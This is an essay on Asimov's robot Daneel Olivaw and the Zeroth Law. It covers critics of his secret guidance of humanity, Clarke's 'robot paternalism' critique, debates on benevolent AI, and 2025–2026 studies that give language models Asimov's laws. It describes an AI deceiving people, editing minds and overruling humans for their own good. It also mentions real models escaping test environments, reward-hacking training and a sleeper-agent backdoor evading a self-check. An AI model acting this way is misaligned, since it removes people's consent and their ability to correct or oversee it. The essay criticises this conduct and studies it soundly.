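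In *Foundation and Chaos*, the Calvinians challenge Daneel's long management of humanity, which has held back human intellectual growth. In the essay *All the Robots and Isaac Asimov*, Bear calls him "a sort of one-robot Illuminati" but also a tragic figure. The Zeroth Law has to be interpreted, so a robot who follows it needs something like a conscience. Bear doubts that Daneel would welcome that burden.

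By the start of Brin's *Foundation's Triumph*, Daneel's side has captured thirty Calvinians and sent them to a secret repair world for conversion to the Zeroth Law, treating a moral disagreement as a mechanical fault. Lodovic Trema, a robot who has lost the Laws and behaves ethically by choice, hijacks their ship and frees them. Seldon, old and in a wheelchair, doubts the telepaths he has recruited. He wonders, "Will the Second Empire be ruled by a shadowy elite?" and knows that Daneel has another plan behind Seldon's.

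Dors, whom the sequels bring back to life, begins *Foundation's Triumph* loyal to Daneel. Trema then gives her Giskard's preserved head, from which she learns how he and Daneel arrived at the Zeroth Law. Switzer (2018), in a review also called *Foundation's Triumph*, quotes her reaction. Dors still thinks that the early Calvinians were wrong and Daneel was right, but she is upset that he and Giskard went ahead "without consulting any humans at all".

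Her complaint is more precise than the Calvinians' because it doesn't depend on the law being false. Even if the law were correct, the robots could still have had no right to adopt it on everyone's behalf. Her complaint is also nearly fair to Asimov's text. In *Robots and Empire*, a human roboticist hears the law and objects to it, but the robots never ask for permission.

One faction finally offers Seldon the chance to travel five hundred years forward and judge Daneel when the robot reveals his plan. According to the Asimov Fandom wiki's page on *Foundation's Triumph*, Seldon bets at the end that people will still be publishing the Encyclopedia Galactica in a thousand years, which would mean that Galaxia had not simply absorbed humanity. Brin hints at the result on his first page by quoting the encyclopedia's 117th edition, dated 1054 years into the Foundation's calendar.

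The fan reviewer loved the book for rescuing humanity from Gaia, but *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* calls this victory sentimental. It notes that Daneel's constant politeness makes the robots creepier, and objects that Brin attributes some of the worst crimes, including the extermination of aliens, to other robot factions.

The sequels also give Daneel an excuse that he lacks in Asimov's own novels. They introduce a disease of "chaos", which makes whole planets become intensely creative and then collapse into violence. If people are ill in this way, holding them back looks more like medical care. This reason for forgiving Daneel doesn't apply to Asimov's version of him.

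### More favourable readings

Aditri Chatterjee's 2026 thesis at the University of British Columbia, *Artificial intelligence*, is about the Daneel of the four robot novels. She argues that his friendship with Baley offers a constructive alternative to the familiar ideas of the robot as a threat to humanity or as a slave. Baley starts out hating robots. Over the series, Daneel develops a self sustained by suffering and empathy, and Chatterjee thinks he and Baley come to respect each other as equals.

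Chatterjee's argument does not extend to Daneel's hidden guidance of humanity. Baley always knows that his partner is a robot, so he can argue with Daneel, insult him and come to see him differently. In *Forward the Foundation*, only Seldon and Dors know what Daneel is. His goodbye to Seldon is as warm as anything in the earlier books, so the friendship Chatterjee describes survives, but Daneel offers it to one man while deceiving the rest of the Empire.

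The Science Fiction Review's fan essay *Daneel Olivaw, Guardian of Humanity* names Daneel as its writer's favourite character in the series. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* suggests that he inspires this affection because a robot who watches over humanity for twenty thousand years and interferes as little as possible is close to the idea of God. It raises the possibility that Asimov, having done without God, wanted to manufacture a new one. It also criticises the robots as one more set of hidden controllers in a series that already had too many.

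In the Apple television series *Foundation*, which began in 2021, Demerzel looks like a woman, is played by Laura Birn, and has an owner. She is the power behind a line of cloned emperors, but the first Cleon implanted a chip that forces her to protect his dynasty. Looper's *Foundation Season 3* explains that her own conclusions in that season centre on the Zeroth Law. Her programming can still overrule them. One of the clones puts a baby emperor in the path of a disintegrating beam, and she has to step into it to try to save him, which destroys her.

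## Daneel's rule in the debate about paternalistic AI

While critics argued over whether Daneel was right, Clarke, an information technology consultant, asked the more practical question of whether Asimov's rules could reliably control a real machine. He used the stories as a thought experiment in two articles for the magazine *IEEE Computer*, in December 1993 and January 1994.

Clarke used many of Asimov's short stories and the four robot novels, ending with *Robots and Empire*. He called it Asimov's last full-length novel, although Asimov had published several more by then. He cited none of the Foundation books and never named Daneel. But Daneel states the Zeroth Law in the passages Clarke quoted, so his criticism applies to the rule Daneel follows in *Forward the Foundation*.

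### Robot paternalism

Clarke's argument is about who gets to judge. Under the Three Laws, a robot has only as much freedom of action as humans allow it. The Zeroth Law requires a judgement about the whole species, and the robots adopt it because they think they can make that judgement better than anyone else. That belief gives them a reason to overrule any human who disagrees, which Clarke called "robot paternalism".

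The same reasoning leads to manipulation. People would be alarmed to learn that a robot could read minds, and alarm is a kind of harm. A mind-reading robot may therefore make anyone who finds out forget it, for their own protection. Daneel does something close to this when he adjusts Seldon's mind to protect his own secret. In *Robots and Empire* the robots go further, deciding that it is not enough to choose between groups of people and that "we must be able to shape".

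Clarke concluded that robots could take over without using force. He also feared that they would eventually count themselves as part of humanity, and later as the whole of it. Robots reason somewhat like this in Asimov's story "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974). They decide that they must obey whichever human is fittest in mind, character and knowledge, and one then judges his companion robot to be a fitter human than the others. Daneel avoids this mistake. The robots in *Robots and Empire* define human beings as all members of *Homo sapiens*, and twenty thousand years later Daneel is still working for humans, although he plans to merge them into Galaxia.

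Clarke expected people under robot rule to stagnate. With no challenges left, they would become "placid, comfortable, and unmoving", and he quoted a passage from *The Robots of Dawn* (1983) in which history becomes "almost soporific". This objection applies less well to Daneel, because the people who stagnate in the robot novels are mainly the Spacers, who live on the first colony worlds surrounded by robot servants, while Daneel's subjects don't know that a robot is guiding them. Their Empire is decaying too, but Asimov presents Daneel as slowing the decay.

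Clarke wrongly predicted that any later novels in the series would be about robots, with humans in "bit" parts. *Forward the Foundation* came out in the same year as his first article. In it, Daneel leaves after the first of four parts, and a human is the main character for the rest of the book.

Clarke took his remedy from democratic politics, in which some other body must be able to review and override even the most senior decision-maker. The Zeroth Law has no such provision. He also concluded more broadly that Asimov's stories, taken together, disprove the idea Asimov began with, that a set of rules can reliably control robots.

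### Nobody appointed him

In Brin's sequel, Dors complains that the robots never consulted any humans. Miya Perry, a psychology researcher and executive coach, raises a similar objection to real AI in *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea* (2023), though she doesn't mention Asimov. She argues that people who ask how to make an AI benevolent are already handing it moral decisions that belong to humans. She thinks the wish for such a machine comes from a fear that humans are "too stupid, too evil, or too insane" to decide their own fate.

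The best reply is that nobody needs permission to prevent a catastrophe. In Asimov's first robot story, a robot snatches a little girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her, and it would be absurd to say he should have asked first. Viliam made a related point in a comment on *"Benevolent [ie, Ruler] AI is a bad idea" and a suggested alternative* (the gears to ascension, 2023), a LessWrong post that shared Perry's essay. Viliam argued that if careful people refuse to build a powerful AI, someone else will. Even an AI that only stopped people from murdering and torturing each other would need more power than the murderers.

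But anyone can see the danger from the tractor, and it passes in seconds. Afterwards the girl's parents can decide whether to keep the robot. Daneel's emergency lasts for millennia, and the people he protects never get to make that decision about him. Viliam's argument is a reason to want some protective power in the world, but not to hide it or put it beyond human control.

### He cannot measure humanity's good

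Daneel admits that he can only guess at what is good for humanity. Perry would say that more information could not fully solve his problem, because people have no fixed values for a machine to discover. What they want depends on their surroundings, which would change many times during Daneel's twenty thousand years as guardian. What they say they want is already a product of their culture and experience. She writes that anyone who claims to understand their own values completely will be surprised by their own behaviour in a new enough environment.

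A simple calculation, which is an illustration and doesn't come from the novels, shows why this uncertainty is dangerous. Suppose that Daneel is considering an act that would hurt a few people but might save the Seldon Plan, and that the Plan would spare humanity 29,000 years of turmoil. The expected benefit is the number of years multiplied by the chance that the act makes the difference:

0.01 × 29,000 years = 290 years

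A 1% chance of success counts as 290 years of peace for the whole Galaxy, and almost any harm to individuals looks small beside that. Even a one in ten thousand chance counts as nearly three years. If only Daneel estimates the chance of success, nobody can tell him that his estimate is too high.

The act might also wreck the Plan. If the chance of that is 1% too, the expected benefit is zero. The decision then depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities that nobody knows how to measure. Long before the Zeroth Law existed, Elijah Baley saw that such reasoning could be abused. Clarke quotes Baley's cynical version of the First Law, which lets a robot hurt someone if the robot can prove that it is "for the human being's ultimate good after all".

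Daneel's best defence is that he interferes as little as he can, as when he refuses to alter Joranum's mind. This caution limits the damage he can do by mistake, but a guardian who makes only tiny changes may be unable to stop a catastrophe, and preventing catastrophe was his excuse for acting without permission.

### Secrecy prevents consent and correction

People can't consent to a guardian they don't know about, and they can't correct its mistakes. The physicist Max Tegmark considered such a guardian in *Life 3.0* (2017), which describes twelve possible futures with advanced AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarised them for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. In the "Protector God" scenario, an almost all-powerful AI maximises human happiness but intervenes only in ways that preserve "our feeling of control of our own destiny". It hides so well that many people doubt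 it exists. In the "Benevolent Dictator" scenario, everybody knows that an AI runs society, and most people think this is good.

Conn's summary doesn't mention Asimov, but Daneel falls somewhere between these two scenarios. As First Minister he is a public figure, and people can hate him or try to overthrow him, but they don't know he is a robot. He is also much weaker than the Protector God, and his law requires him to keep humanity from harm, which is a narrower aim than making everyone happy.

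The Protector God preserves people's feeling that they are in control, although they are not. People who feel that they run their own lives have no reason to look for a hidden ruler, so they won't notice when it goes wrong. Clarke saw a further problem for any society that inherits such machines. The values in a complex system tend to be scattered through it, so a later generation would have no single part to replace and might be unable to change those values even after discovering who was in charge.

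Daneel can reply that he let a human, Trevize, make the biggest decision of all, but everyone else still had no say in it. He can also argue that psychohistory stops working when people know the forecast, but that is a rule of Asimov's fictional science. Outside the story, a guardian could work openly. For example, Viliam suggested telling an AI to take care of some things and leave people free to decide the rest.

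### Dependence weakens people

Perry thinks projects to protect people from themselves reduce human agency, whether or not anyone intends them to. She already sees this in small frustrations, such as waiting behind a self-driving car that is too cautious to turn right at a red light. These anecdotes show people being annoyed, which is not the same as being weakened, but they do show how a machine can get in someone's way by being careful on everyone's behalf.

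As an alternative, she imagines a chatbot diary for a man called Jimmy, who comes home miserable because a girl didn't laugh at his jokes. When he tells it that everything sucks, it asks him what "everything" is and when he has felt this way before, until he recognises a pattern in his thinking. The chatbot gives no advice and needs no theory of what is good for him.

Viliam liked the idea but didn't trust the companies that would run it. He suggested that a therapist sponsored by Microsoft might tell its patients that Linux, a free competitor to Windows, was a waste of time. So a chatbot with no plans for humanity could still guide people secretly on behalf of its owner. Such guidance would be more ordinary than Daneel's and, unlike his, would not be well intentioned.

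A guardian can respond to the objection that it makes people dependent by giving up its role. Another commenter, mako yass, argued that a truly benevolent ruler would immediately hand its power over to people with greatly increased abilities. The gears to ascension replied that most attempts to build such a ruler would probably fail and produce one that wasn't benevolent, so it would be better not to design a ruler at all. They preferred an AI that people can audit and that gives everyone a copy of itself.

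Daneel does leave office, but he gives up only his title and keeps his mental powers and his plans.

### *Foundation* in current arguments

Daneel seldom comes up in writing about AI safety, where Asimov usually appears as the author of the laws of robotics. Commentators on AI still refer to the Foundation series, though. James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, used it to argue against pessimism in *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'* (October 2026). He says that people who fear AI have borrowed their script from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, and that Asimov's "story of patience through crisis" suits America better.

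The patience in *Foundation* is an awkward model for a democracy. The Foundation's people get through their crises because Seldon planned ahead and hid the details from them, and in the later novels the robot Daneel guides Seldon. Any comfort readers take from the series as a whole therefore comes partly from the presence of a secret guardian.

The same month, Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, wrote about AI models that had escaped their test environments and hacked into other companies' systems. *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) traces part of the debate over how to govern such systems to speculative fiction. Finn thinks AI has always been a science fictional idea, partly because its builders are trying to reproduce something nobody really understands in humans.

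### Giving models Asimov's laws

Asimov's roboticists had to build the laws into a positronic brain, but researchers today can type them into a language model's instructions. They call a set of such rules a constitution. Two studies from March 2025 tested the laws this way, and a third used them in training.

For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model recall decisions made by robots and AIs in 824 works, mostly science fiction. The model then wrote 9,056 questions about similar situations, with good and bad answers to each. The scored test used only 51 questions from six works, among them *The Terminator* and Asimov's "Runaround", but none of the Daneel novels. Three people judged the answers, and the main results cover the 189 answers on which all three agreed.

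The researchers measured how often Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, agreed with these judges. They also ran an "adversary" version, with a prompt telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, to test whether written rules would still work if the model's own values were corrupt.

| Rules given to the model | Agreement, normal prompt | Agreement, adversary prompt |
|---|---|---|
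| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws and Zeroth Law | 91.0% | 72.5% |
| "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The model without rules was at a disadvantage because the researchers had to ask it whether an answer was desirable, which is vaguer than asking whether an answer breaks a rule. Adding the Zeroth Law made no difference under the normal prompt, but improved the result by about three answers out of 189 under the adversary prompt.

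The one-line rule, which comes from the AI company Anthropic, is the closest in spirit to the Zeroth Law of all the rules in the table. It did as well as Asimov's laws when the model's values were sound, but worse than random guessing under the adversary prompt. The researchers explain that such a general rule leaves the model to decide what "best" means. The Zeroth Law depends on Daneel's judgement in the same way.

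The researchers also had a model label the reasons for fictional machines' bad decisions. The most common was misinterpreting instructions, at 14.8%. "Utilitarian calculation", which makes almost any harm seem small compared with 290 years of peace, was second at 14.6%.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) covers more ordinary dangers, using pictures of homes and offices and injury reports from American hospitals. Gemini's answers matched people's 85.1% of the time with the Three Laws and 83.6% with no rules. Under the adversary prompt, those figures fell to 65.1% and 33.6%. The best generated constitution scored 87.7% without the adversary prompt and 80.9% with it.

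On the injury questions alone, the Three Laws slightly lowered Gemini's score, from 89.7% to 87.6%. The researchers give the example of a robot that follows the laws strictly and so might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because cutting the patient is an injury.

The researchers also print part of a constitution that a model generated from science fiction, and Daneel would break much of it. One rule reads, "I should be transparent about my operations, goals, and capabilities to humans." Others forbid manipulation and require the robot to seek outside checks on its own analysis. These constitutions are meant for research, and the researchers don't recommend using them as they stand, but the rules are much closer to Clarke's idea of review than to the Zeroth Law.

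Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, used the Three Laws as a kind of conscience. He trained a small model, Qwen3-4b, to cheat at coding tasks, which tends to make a model behave worse in general. During training, the model also checked its answers against the laws and rewrote those that failed. A second training signal, with a tenth of the weight of the first, pushed it towards the rewritten answers. A larger model then scored the trained model's replies to 24 harmless questions. The average over five runs was 91 out of 100, compared with 85 for a model trained without a safeguard.

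Kolář got nearly the same results whether he added Asimov's Zeroth Law, asked what Jesus would do, or asked what a reasonable, law-abiding person would do. Having the model check itself seems to matter much more than which ethical code it checks against.

None of the three studies measures long-term covert guidance. They score individual answers and instructions, and Daneel would probably do well on such a test, since he is considerate and hates to injure anyone. Kolář came closest when he tried his method on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave well until a trigger sets off its hidden behaviour. The self-check found nothing wrong until the trigger had set off that behaviour.
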